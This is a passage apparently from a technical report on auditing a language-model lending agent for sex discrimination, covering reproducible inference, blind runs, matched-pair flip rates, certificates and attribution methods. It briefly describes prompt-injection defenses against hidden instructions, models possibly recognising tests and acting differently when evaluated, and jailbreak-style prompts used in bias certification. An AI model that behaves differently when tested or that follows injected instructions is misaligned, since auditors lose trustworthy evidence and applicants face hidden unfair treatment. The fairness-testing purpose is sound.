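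Reproducible inference is more useful for replaying a decision, and the slowdown it causes has shrunk quickly. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that one request requiring reproducible output could force a whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It instead generates text quickly, checks it and redoes any part that differs from the reproducible result. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels and instead pads batches to a fixed shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's size and shape, but to protect a single request. By November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the delay per token on two open models to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing reproducible modes.

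Even a setting labeled "deterministic" may not make runs repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) defines a deterministic system as one that produces exactly the same token scores every time for a fixed model, configuration, prompt and sampler state. The paper tested the reproducible modes of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang, and found mismatches in both when it varied details such as batch size, how the server split up long prompts and whether it reused earlier work. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors could also change a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can alter everything that follows. A lender that wants to replay Bennett's refusal next year should therefore record the hardware and server settings as well as the prompt.

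### Choosing the default

Any fixed default satisfies noninterference, but different defaults can produce different decisions. Devriese and Piessens note that a program can test whether it has received the default and behave differently if it has. A language model may also respond differently to a default, even without an explicit test. For example, it might take a blank title to mean that the applicant declined to answer or that the form is incomplete. Placeholders can also be unlike the text a model was trained on, which may be why GPT-4o refused so many requests in the Japanese hiring study.

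A realistic default such as "Mr." avoids the blank but can clash with the rest of the application. Suppose the lender replaces only the title, and these are the chances of approval for two applicants with the same finances. The numbers are invented:

| Title in every blind run | Letter mentions maternity leave | Letter mentions sick leave | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr." | 48% | 62% | 14 points |
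| "Ms." | 57% | 59% | 2 points |
| Blank | 52% | 60% | 8 points |

The real title has no effect in any row, but the default "Mr." does the most harm to applicants who mention maternity leave, nearly all of them women, because it makes their letters look inconsistent. The lender has to choose the default and how to redact the letter together, and test the combination.

Removing more text is not always better. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defends against prompt injection by rerunning an agent with weakened versions of the material it has read. Removing too much made the agent useless, while removing too little left hidden instructions working, so the defense uses several versions with different amounts removed. A lender could likewise test several redactions before choosing one to use for all applicants.

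Another option is to draw the title at random for each run. If the draw gives "Mr." with probability *w*, the chance of approval is

w × P("Mr.", u) + (1 − w) × P("Ms.", u),

where each *P* is the chance of approval with that title. The applicant's real title still does not appear. With *w* at one half, the two applicants in the table would have chances of 52.5% and 60.5%. This keeps every form realistic, but it makes the result depend partly on luck, which a refused applicant may find hard to accept. Whichever method the lender uses, it must not choose the default after looking at the applicant.

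### Enforcement and detection

Running a blind copy guarantees nothing unless the lender acts on the copy's decision. TightLip, an earlier system that Devriese and Piessens discuss, ran a second process with confidential data removed and compared its behavior with that of the original. This could detect some leaks, but TightLip let the original continue as long as the two matched, so the output still came from the process that had the confidential data. Once the two processes diverged, comparing them further revealed little.

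A lender would have the same problem if the full agent decided and a blind run checked it. The runs might agree by chance, or disagree only because of sampling. Acting on disagreements can even bring the attribute back into an otherwise sound process. Suppose the blind run approves Bennett, the full run refuses her, and the lender sends every disagreement to an underwriter. If the full run refuses more women, more women will face a second review, even though the blind runs did not use their titles. The lender can record such disagreements for later study, but they should not affect the application.

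No published system appears to apply secure multi-execution under that name to a language-model agent, though some existing tools could support it. For example, Garby and colleagues' LLMbda has a command that clears the conversation with the model, which a programmer could use to start a blind run.

The closest relative dates from 2024. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, wanted to avoid labeling an answer with sources that it did not need. Their system works in four steps:

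1. Run the model on all the documents and keep the answer.
2. Search for a less restricted set of documents under which that answer would be almost as likely.
3. Run the model again on that set alone.
4. Return only the new answer, with the label of the smaller set.

On 64 invented lookup questions with 14 documents each, the search found exactly the right labels 86% of the time. Asking the model which documents it had used worked at most 13% of the time. The models were from the Llama 2 family, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

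Siddiqui and colleagues argue that mistakes in the search can't make the result unsafe, because the new answer depends only on the documents that the model received in the second run. That is true of the text of the answer. But the system chooses those documents after consulting the full set, and the choice can reveal the attribute. Consider an agent that refuses "Ms." and approves everyone else, including applicants with a blank title:

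| | "Mr." | "Ms." |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the title | approve | refuse |
| Is that answer likely without the title? | yes | no |
| Context for the second run | without the title | with the title |
| Label on the decision | none | may carry sex |
| Policy engine | allows it | blocks it |

Men get an automatic approval and women get no decision. The lender can prevent this by choosing the restricted context for everyone in advance. The search is then unnecessary, and the method becomes an ordinary blind run.

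### Measuring the effect on one application

The lender may still want to know how much difference the title would have made for Bennett. It can compare runs that include her title with runs that replace it with a default, as long as none of them affects her application. If the default is blank, the comparison mixes the effect of "Ms." with the effect of leaving the field empty. Comparing "Ms." with "Mr." shows the effect of sex more clearly.

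Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If the chance of approval is 60% with one title and 65% with the other, the lender needs about 1,470 independent runs with each title to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the chances are 40% and 60%, about 95 runs with each title are enough.

Those runs must not repeat real actions. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another defense against prompt injection, one that meets this requirement. The system saves the agent's state whenever a tool returns data. It later restores that state, changes part of the input and has the model choose its next action, using the recorded tool results and without carrying out any action. A lender could replay Bennett's application this way without contacting the credit bureau again.

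Sharing the random draws between the two versions reduces the number of runs. A method called Gumbel-max sampling makes this possible. For each possible token *v*, the software draws a random number U(v) from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest value of

log p(v) + U(v).

This selects each token with exactly its usual probability p(v). To replay the run, the software keeps the draws, changes the title and recomputes the probabilities. Suppose the draws were 0.2 for "approve" and 0.6 for "refuse":

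| | Original, "Ms." | Replay, "Mr." |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "approve" | 50% | 65% |
| Total for "approve" | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 | −0.43 + 0.2 = −0.23 |
| Total for "refuse" | −0.69 + 0.6 = −0.09 | −1.05 + 0.6 = −0.45 |
| Output | refuse | approve |

Over many shared draws, these two versions would disagree 15% of the time, which equals the gap in their approval rates. With separate draws, they would disagree 50% of the time. In the earlier example of 60% and 65%, if a single token determines the decision, sharing the draws reduces the number of runs needed from about 1,470 with each title to about 150 pairs.

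*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this method because it keeps the replay close to the original. If a change raises the odds of the chosen token against every alternative, the replay produces that token again. But other sampling methods can have the same probabilities and give different results for what would have happened in a particular run. The claim that Bennett herself would have been approved as a "Mr." therefore depends on the sampling method, although the average effect of an applicant's title does not.

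If nobody stored the random draws, a tester can sometimes reconstruct a set that would have produced the observed text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a procedure for sampling such sets. The procedure requires the model's scores for every token, which a lender renting a model may not be able to get. Many sets of draws fit the same text, so the tester should repeat the replay with several.

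Replaying a whole agent is harder, because changing an early token can lead to different tool calls. He et al. keep the second run aligned by giving it the original run's history at every step. This isolates the input's effect on the next action, but it would hide the effect of an earlier request for a payslip, since both runs would share that history. To measure the title's total effect, the lender has to let the runs diverge.

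The tools may then return something that was not in the original run. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied this in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, using an agent that configures a simulated 5G network. They replayed the model's random draws but had to estimate the network's randomness from its recorded behavior, using a simplified simulator. Across 100 tests, their error in predicting data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the more detailed simulation that stood in for the real network. A lender has an easier task when both versions request the same credit record, because it can reuse the stored reply. If only the "Mr." version requests an employer's reference, no stored reply exists, and the tester must either obtain the reference or guess its contents.

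## Testing with matched applicants

Replaying Laura Bennett's application with a different title shows how the title affected one case. The lender has to repeat the comparison on many applicants to make a claim about its applicants in general. In a matched-pair test, the tester submits each case in two versions that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions receive different decisions.

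### Steps in a test

1. Choose cases that resemble the lender's real applications.
2. Make two versions of each case that differ in one signal, such as the title.
3. Before collecting results, write down how the analysis will work.
4. Run the complete agent on both versions, with its memory and tools.
5. Submit each version again unchanged. The rate at which identical inputs get different decisions is the noise floor.
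6. Compare the flip rate with the noise floor, and check whether the flips favor one sex.
7. Report the result along with the smallest effect that the test could have detected.

Borderline cases are the most informative, because a small influence rarely changes an easy decision. In AgentFairBench, a benchmark by Morla and colleagues, Anthropic's Haiku model advanced 99.3% of the job candidates written to be clearly strong, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clearly weak ones. Changing the name could hardly affect the outcome for the strong or weak candidates. A lender can test extra borderline applications, as long as it weights them by their real share of applications when it reports an overall flip rate. The cases also need realistic detail, since Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias can work on bare test prompts but fail on more detailed ones.

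The tester should run the whole agent because a model may behave differently inside a larger system. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring committees of several agents. When GPT-5.4-mini assessed British candidates on its own, it recommended further investigation of White and Black candidates at nearly the same rate, over 87% for both. When a committee of agents running on that model assessed them, the rates were 30.5% for White candidates and 35.7% for Black candidates. The gap may have been smaller for the single model partly because rates as high as 87% leave less room for one.

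Choosing the analysis in advance matters because reasonable choices can lead to different results. Morla and colleagues changed their plan after noticing that it counted some overlapping data twice. Four of their tests were significant under the new plan. The original plan would have given six, and a stricter correction for multiple tests would have given three. An earlier version of their paper also reported a nearly significant gap in how often a model asked for more information about different groups. A bug had discarded two thirds of the data for that model, and the gap disappeared once they fixed the bug.

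### No flips in 300 pairs

Suppose the lender tests 300 randomly chosen applications and the decision never changes. If the true flip rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent pairs is (1 − p)^300. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 1%. For any test without flips, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs.

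The limit applies only to applications like those tested, and only if the pairs are independent. A lender that puts 30 pairs of names on the same 10 letters gets 300 pairs but has tested only 10 letters. Even a 1% flip rate would affect 100 of every 10,000 people.

The upper limit is much higher for small groups. If 8% of applicants mention maternity leave, about 24 of the 300 pairs will come from them, and no flips in 24 pairs gives an upper limit of 11.7%. To lower the limit to 1%, the lender needs 299 pairs from that group.

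### When identical applications get different decisions

An agent that samples its outputs will produce some flips even if the title has no effect. Let *p* be an applicant's chance of approval with "Ms." and *q* the chance with "Mr.". If the runs are independent, the two versions disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two submissions with "Ms." disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two with "Mr." disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is the noise floor. Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves

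(p − q)².

If the chances of approval are 40% and 60%, the gap adds 0.2², or 4 percentage points, to the flip rate. Because the gap is squared, a small one barely changes the flip rate. A five-point gap adds only a quarter of a percentage point.

Suppose the lender measures a flip rate of 5% and a noise floor of 4%. With 300 pairs of each kind, that is 15 flips against 12, which could easily be chance. The lender would need about 6,700 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. A real difference of this size would still matter, because it could mean that the title decides the outcome for 1% of applicants, or that it shifts the chance of approval by 50 percentage points for 4% of them.

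If the title has no effect, each flip is equally likely to favor "Ms." or "Mr." Suppose 12 of the 15 flips favor "Mr." and 3 favor "Ms." A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 3.5% of the time. The estimated effect is a gap in approval rates of (12 − 3)/300, or 3 percentage points.

With 300 pairs and a flip rate near 5%, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 3.6 percentage points. Having the same chance of detecting a one-point gap takes about 3,900 pairs. If a lender reports "no significant difference" without stating the size of gap its test could reliably detect, readers can't tell whether the agent is fair or the test was too small to detect a difference.

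The direction test misses effects that cancel out. Teuber and Beckert's example program approves one gender for small loans and the other for large ones, so its decision would flip in every pair, half in each direction. The lender therefore needs to check both the direction of the flips and their total number.

### Comparing a change of sex with a change of wording

Language models also react to changes in wording that have nothing to do with sex. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, it did so 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. For a larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

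Yang and colleagues argue that editing a text never changes one variable alone. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the gender and the wording, and the model may react to either. They therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The shares have to match because larger edits flip the model's answer more often. On one question about whether patients could manage their condition at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed text rose from 5% to 60%.

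A change that exceeds the variation between resubmissions of the same input may still be no larger than the change a paraphrase causes. In a second medical dataset, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repeated sampling, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues also reran DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decision scenarios that vary a person's race, gender or age, on two Llama models. Some effects were large enough to raise a 50% chance of a favorable answer to 73%, but none of the 14 comparisons between groups showed an effect significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

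A lender should not use the paraphrase baseline to excuse a real effect. If changing "Ms." to "Mr." changes the probability of approval, noninterference fails, even if rewording a sentence would have changed it just as much. Resubmitting identical inputs tests whether the title affects decisions, while paraphrasing tests whether the agent is more sensitive to the title than to other small edits. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes it harder to show that the title has a larger effect. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the title change from a paraphrase, not as proof that gender has no effect.

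Another of their experiments shows why flips alone can mislead. They asked models whether 4,472 biographies described professors or nurses. For Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But the model's probabilities showed a consistent bias. Making a biography female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%, though most biographies were so clear that the answer stayed the same. A lender whose provider reveals token probabilities can look for such shifts directly. If an agent takes several steps, checking the probability of the final word is not enough, because the applicant's title may already have changed an earlier step.

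### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They invented 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients, leaving out anything that indicated race or sex. They then submitted each profile under six names, one for each combination of race (White, Black or Hispanic) and sex. The results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring.

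The instructions also varied. Some told the model to decide at once, while others told it to reason first, to simulate a panel with an advocate and a skeptic, or to say whether it needed more information. A fifth version matched the length of the reasoning instruction without asking for reasoning. Each decision came from a single model call. One model wrote both sides of the panel's discussion, and no tool ran in response to requests for information. The benchmark therefore can't show how bias might develop as an agent works through several steps.

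In an early draft of the paper, Morla and colleagues made a statistical error that other testers could easily repeat. For each profile, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between the scores from two submissions of the same input. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they initially read as substantial disparity.

Six scores naturally spread further than two. Let F(x) be the chance that a score is at most *x*. With *k* independent scores, the chance that all of them are at most *x* is F(x)^k, and the chance that all are above *x* is (1 − F(x))^k. Otherwise *x* lies between the lowest and highest scores. Adding up that remaining chance over all values of *x* gives the expected spread:

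E[spread] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx.

For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.128 standard deviations with two scores and 2.534 with six, which is 2.25 times as large. If two identical submissions differ by 4 points on average, six will spread over about 9 points even when names have no effect. Comparing six scores instead of two accounts for almost all of the 2.4 in the early draft.

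Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If every version has a 10% chance of approval, two submissions get different decisions 18% of the time, but six submissions get mixed decisions 47% of the time, which is 2.6 times as often. Comparing six names with six draws of ordinary noise corrects for this. After the correction, the typical spread across names was 0.88 times what noise alone would produce.

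Morla and colleagues also used a randomization test to check whether some groups consistently scored higher than others:

1. Average each group's scores across all the profiles.
2. Record the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
3. Shuffle the six group labels within each profile and calculate the gap again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and find how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

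If names have no effect, the labels are interchangeable, so the real gap should resemble the gaps produced by shuffling them. The test does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. Shuffling within each profile keeps a strong candidate's scores separate from a weak candidate's. The test can't use the spread within each profile as its measure, because shuffling labels never changes the profile's highest or lowest score.

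Of 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions, four showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring:

| Model and instructions | Adjusted p-value | Largest flip rate against the White male name | Lowest group's selection rate as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, decide at once | 0.003 | 16.7% | 77% |
| Llama, decide at once | 0.005 | 4.2% | 97% |
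| Fable, simulated panel | 0.011 | 4.2% | 94% |
| Sonnet, simulated panel | 0.042 | 4.2% | 88% |

In all four, candidates with White male names scored lowest, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In the first row, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with White male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. The first rate is 77% of the second, which is below the 80% that US regulators use as a warning sign in employment, but the result comes from 24 invented candidates.

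The direction of the difference has some further support. Averaged over the models and instructions, White male names came last among the original 12 candidates and again among the 12 added later. If the group had been chosen in advance, this would happen by chance about once in 36 attempts. But nobody predicted that this group would come last, and each group had only five names, so a few unusual names could be responsible. Törnberg also found a larger difference by dialect, which disadvantaged Black writers, and this is another reason not to generalize from names to other signals.

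The tests found no significant difference in lending. Most of Haiku's lending tests used 12 profiles and submitted each version three times, which gave a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of noise and a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. A large effect on scores is therefore unlikely, but the tests could have missed a moderate one. Haiku also approved 93.8% of the borderline loan applicants, which left little room for decisions to flip. An underwriter who reviewed the loan profiles found them realistic but rated them only 2.92 out of 5 for having enough information to decide. Real loan files contain more information that a model could react to.

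### Differences that final decisions hide

A test that measures only approvals can miss unequal treatment earlier in the process. Zhao and colleagues built committees of several agents with assigned roles, such as recruiter and technical lead. Starting from real anonymized résumés, they varied names, ages, universities, hobbies and career gaps, and collected 311,494 records from three models.

Career gaps barely changed hiring rates, but GPT-5.4-mini flagged concerns related to gaps in its private assessments of 94% of candidates with a gap, compared with 32% of those without one. Part of that difference is expected, since an assessor has less to mention when a résumé has no gap. The committees also asked for more skeptical investigation of candidates with gaps.

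The similar hiring rates may partly reflect lenient committees. The committees hired 92.5% of candidates in the baseline for a later experiment, so even a real penalty would seldom have led to a rejection. The researchers asked the agents to write the private assessments, and that request may have changed the agents' behavior. The agents also only requested investigations, and nobody carried them out. A lender could collect stronger evidence by counting the documents its live agent requests.

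In that later experiment, a general reminder to avoid bias did not reduce the combined measure of unfairness. Instructions aimed at the specific problems the researchers had found reduced it by 72.3%, while the hiring rate fell by 1.9 points. Testing intermediate steps can therefore help a lender fix an agent as well as judge it.

Other studies suggest testing whole systems. Morla and colleagues cite a 2025 credit-scoring simulation by Madigan and colleagues, in which groups of agents showed bias that no individual agent accounted for. They also cite *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which swapped patients' gender in emergency-department cases and found measurable differences in the models' decisions.

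### Certified bounds

Some researchers offer certificates against bias. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, certify a model by sampling from a precisely described set of prompts:

1. Draw a random piece of text from a stated distribution.
2. Add it to the start of two or more prompts that differ only in a demographic word.
3. Collect the model's responses and have a detector judge whether they show bias.
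4. Repeat 50 times, then calculate limits on the probability of an unbiased result.

The calculation is similar to the one for 300 pairs without a flip. If all 50 samples pass, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or about 93%. The base is 0.025 because the method splits the 5% chance of error between a lower and an upper limit. The same split would raise the upper limit for 300 pairs without a flip from 1.0% to 1.2%.

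The choice of distribution can change the result greatly. Mistral 7B gave unbiased responses 100% of the time to one set of prompts about professions. When random mixtures of instructions designed to defeat safety training were added to the prompts, the average lower and upper limits on that rate were 22% and 42%. GPT-4's rate was 99.8% without the added text, and its limits with the text were 80% and 96%. These models are old, but the example still shows that a certificate for ordinary applications would not apply to letters written to manipulate the agent.

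The certificate also describes an average, so some prompts could still produce biased responses every time. It depends on the detector, which agreed with people's judgments in only 76% of cases in the test on professions. The detector could also count refusals to answer as unbiased. *Lumos* (2025) expresses the same kind of test in a general framework for certifying language-model systems, and also relies on an outside judge.

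A lender's version would not need a bias detector, because software can tell "approve" from "refuse". The lender could publish a program that draws applications at random from its archive and changes the title. An auditor could then use it to draw a fresh sample and check the limit. The certificate would cover applications drawn by that program, using that model and those settings.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, offer a different guarantee, which applies while the model is writing. Their method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with sensitive words masked. It blends the two sets of token scores and, wherever possible, allows only tokens that are likely enough in both. The method guarantees that the allowed tokens will include the correct next token at a chosen rate, such as 95%, if new cases resemble those used for calibration.

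That does not make the decision independent of the title. Suppose the chance of approval is 40% with "Ms.", 60% with "Mr." and 50% with the title masked. Blending the masked and unmasked scores equally gives approval rates of about 45% and 55%. This halves the gap, but the title can still affect the choice between approval and rejection even when both decision words remain on the allowed list. Fayyazi and colleagues also state that their main theorem covers a single step, not a whole chain of reasoning.

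### What else a name signals

Names can suggest social status and birthplace as well as sex or race. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers about the names in AgentFairBench. The volunteers associated Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings but never did so for White names. They assumed people with Hispanic names were foreign-born in 95% of ratings.

Pronunciation could help explain why White male names scored low in hiring, since the volunteers rated them second hardest to pronounce among the six groups. Removing everyone with the surname Schroeder, including the hardest name to pronounce, still left White male names lowest in three of the four significant results. That makes pronunciation a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

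Morla and colleagues accept that their test measures a response to everything a name suggests. The test is still useful, because an applicant whose name counts against her is disadvantaged whatever the cause. To separate the causes, a tester can use many names with similar class associations. For sex, the tester can also keep the surname fixed and vary other signals, such as a title or a pronoun. If "Ms.", "she" and a range of women's names all lower the chance of approval, a peculiarity of one name can't plausibly explain the result.

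### Changing a name and changing a person's sex

Matched-pair tests don't establish counterfactual fairness. Changing the name on Bennett's form doesn't change her income, but a man with her background might have had a different income. Morla and colleagues say their own benchmark has this limitation.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) divides the gap in outcomes between two groups into three parts. The direct effect of sex, for example, is what remains when everything that sex influences is held fixed. The indirect effect runs through things that sex influences, such as income. The spurious part comes from background characteristics that happen to differ between the groups, such as age. Suppose men's approval rate is 15 percentage points higher than women's, with 3 points direct, 8 indirect and 4 spurious. A matched-pair test that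 changes every direct signal of sex could detect at most the 3 direct points. The other 12 would appear only in a comparison of real approval rates, and that comparison alone could not show where they came from.

A test can also miss a proxy that stays the same in both versions. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank whose system learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Changing the applicant's recorded religion doesn't change the old posts. The system could refuse everyone who celebrates a particular holiday and still pass a test that varied only the recorded religion. To catch this, the tester would have to change the posts as well.

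The narrower test is still relevant for a US lender because the rule against using sex is closer to noninterference than to counterfactual fairness. The lender can use the test to support the claim that changing the title and first name did not change decisions, but not the claim that a man in her position would have received the same decision.

### Whether sex can be varied on its own

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection. Causal models of fairness usually treat sex as a trait that causes other things, such as a choice of occupation or time off for children. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex *is* as a social category. Part of being a woman in a particular society is facing certain expectations about work and family. If so, changing a person's sex also changes its social meaning, and no version of Bennett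 differs from her in sex alone.

The usual reply is that the tester in a matched-pair test changes a word on a form, not anyone's sex, and observes what the agent does. The tester can do this without settling what sex is. If "Ms." lowers the chance of approval, the lender has a problem whichever theory of social categories is correct.

This reply defends the experiment but not every conclusion drawn from it. The tester still had to decide that "Ms." was the right signal and that the maternity leave should stay in the letter. Suppose an agent treats both titles alike but penalizes any mention of maternity leave. A test that changes only the title will find no difference. If maternity leave is an effect of sex, the test has missed an indirect effect, and if it is part of what being a woman means socially, the test has missed part of sex itself. Either way, the lender has to judge separately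 whether penalizing maternity leave is discriminatory.

### Tests that a model may recognize

Each call in AgentFairBench contained one version of one profile, so the model could not see that a matching version existed. It might still have detected that it was being tested, because every emergency patient's profile included a statement that it was synthetic. Several of the names, including Lakisha and Jamal, also come from a famous 2004 study of hiring discrimination that is probably in many models' training data. A model trained to avoid visible bias could be more careful when such clues are present.

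Morla and colleagues did not measure whether recognizing a test changed any decision. To make recognition less likely, a lender can use real past applications, ordinary names from its customer base and the live agent's exact instructions. The lender can also compare the agent's approval rate and document requests on test cases with those on similar real applications. A large difference would suggest that the agent treats tests differently, although matching rates would not rule this out.

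If a lender knows which applications are an outside auditor's tests, it could route them to a different agent. The auditor can make this harder by submitting the tests through the ordinary application channel, mixed with real applications. The lender's credit-bureau lookups must then return genuine-looking records for the test applicants, which usually requires the bureau's cooperation.

### Cases that nobody tested

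However large the sample, a statistical limit on the failure rate still allows rare failures. An agent that discriminates only against widows applying for business loans could pass a test of 300 random pairs if none of them involved a widow. Testers can search such groups deliberately, and adaptive methods can reduce the number of queries they need. Morla and colleagues cite work by Hartmann and colleagues (2026) in which these methods reached a target accuracy with up to 40 times fewer queries than ordinary sampling by group. But someone still has to think of the relevant groups, and there are far too many possible combinations to cover.

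A test result can also stop being valid when the provider updates the model. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning improved a model's responses overall but widened the difference in quality between demographic versions of the same prompt. The reward model that graded the responses gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a White or male person. An update that makes an agent more capable could therefore introduce a gap that the last test had ruled out. The lender should repeat the test after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

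Demir and colleagues also point out that results from yes-or-no questions may not carry over to free text. An agent could refuse women and men at equal rates but give men more useful advice on how to qualify next time. To detect this, the lender has to compare the letters as well as the decisions.

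## Attributing a decision to parts of the input

Matched-pair tests estimate how often an applicant's title changes a decision. If the agent refuses Laura Bennett, she will want to know which parts of her own application led to the refusal. An attribution method scores how much each span of the input (a continuous stretch of text, such as the title or one sentence of the letter) contributed to the decision. A lender might hope to clear itself by showing that every span revealing her sex scored close to zero.

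### Removing one span at a time

The simplest method deletes a span, runs the agent again and records how much the chance of refusal changes. Let v(S) be the chance of refusal when the agent receives only the spans in the set *S*, and let *N* be the full set. The removal score of span *i* is

v(N) − v(N without i).

Suppose three spans matter in Bennett's application: the title and first name on her form, the sentence about maternity leave in her letter, and some late payments in her bureau record. The agent is more likely to refuse women, and either the form or the letter is enough to identify her as one. These numbers are invented:

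| Spans the agent receives | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 20% |
| Form, letter or both | 40% |
| Late payments only | 50% |
| Late payments with the form, the letter or both | 70% |

With all three spans present, the chance of refusal is 70%. Removing the late payments lowers it to 40%, so they score 30 points. Removing the title and name leaves it at 70%, because the letter still reveals her sex. Removing the sentence in the letter also leaves it at 70%, because the form still reveals it. These two spans each score zero, even though Bennett's sex adds 20 points to her chance of refusal.

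*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that removal always fails in this way when an input contains two or more interchangeable copies of the same content. The team also tested removal on four small open models. They took prompts containing a value that the model's output repeated, added two more copies of the value and one unrelated span, and checked whether each method scored the original value above the unrelated span. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a span the output used outscores one it did not use, so 50% is no better than guessing. Removal scored 92.9% to 96.6% without the extra copies and 54.0% to 68.8% with them. Their own tool, which uses the model's attention, scored 99.0% to 100.0% with the copies.

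A lender can avoid the problem by removing every sign of the applicant's sex at once, but it has to find them all first. If it overlooks the "she" in the stored summary, removing the form and the letter together can still produce a score of zero.

The score also depends on what replaces the span. In the earlier invented example of blind runs, the effect of "Ms." on applicants who mentioned maternity leave is 5 points compared with a blank title and 9 points compared with "Mr.". A score is hard to interpret unless the report names the replacement.

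### Averaging over combinations

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a joint result among those who contributed to it. To calculate them for Bennett's application, a tester starts with none of the three spans and adds them one at a time. Each span gets credit for the change in the chance of refusal when it arrives. The tester repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. For *n* spans, this gives

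φ(i) = Σ w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)], where w(S) = 1 / [n × C(n − 1, |S|)].

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. |S| is the number of spans in *S*, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size.

The title and name arrive before the letter in half of the orders, and then they add 20 points. In the other half they add nothing, so their average is 10. The same reasoning gives the letter 10 points:

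| Span | Removal score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Title and first name | 0 | 10 |
| Maternity leave in the letter | 0 | 10 |
| Late payments | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 50 |

The Shapley values add up to the full difference between a 70% and a 20% chance of refusal, but spans that reveal the same information split the credit. If five interchangeable spans revealed Bennett's sex and had a combined effect of 20 points, each would get only 4, and a lender that reported them separately could make the effect look negligible. The lender should also report the effect of changing all five together.

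*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, builds a family of measures on these ideas. The basic measure replaces one input with a value drawn at random from the population and records how much some quantity changes. In one example, a moving company hires 20% of female applicants. Randomizing the gender field does not change that rate, but randomizing the applicants' ability to lift heavy weights raises it. The company's system therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, even though the two are correlated. The quantity can also be the gap between women's and men's approval rates, and the measure then identifies the proxies that cause the gap.

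For a single person, the basic measure of an input's influence is the probability that replacing the input with a random value would change the decision about that person. This probability is often zero. Datta and colleagues describe a program that approves only people who are both old and well paid. Changing only the age or only the income of a young, poorly paid applicant doesn't change the decision, although both inputs matter. They also trained a program to predict whether people earned over $50,000 a year, and for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence. They therefore extended the measure to sets of inputs and used Shapley values to divide a set's influence among its members.

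The reason for using Shapley values is that no other method satisfies three conditions together: inputs with the same effect in every combination get the same score, the scores add up to the total influence, and an input that contributes more in every combination never gets a lower score. The total for one person is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant would have received a different decision. If a lender approves 80% of applicants, the scores add up to 0.8 for someone it refused and 0.2 for someone it approved. A score of 0.1 for sex is therefore half of the total for an approved applicant but an eighth for a refused one.

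The calculation takes a lot of computation, because 20 spans have more than a million combinations. Testers usually sample the combinations, and they also have to run the agent many times to estimate each chance of refusal. By the formula that Datta and colleagues use, about 740 runs are enough to estimate one such chance to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 are needed to get within one point.

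### The same score for different agents

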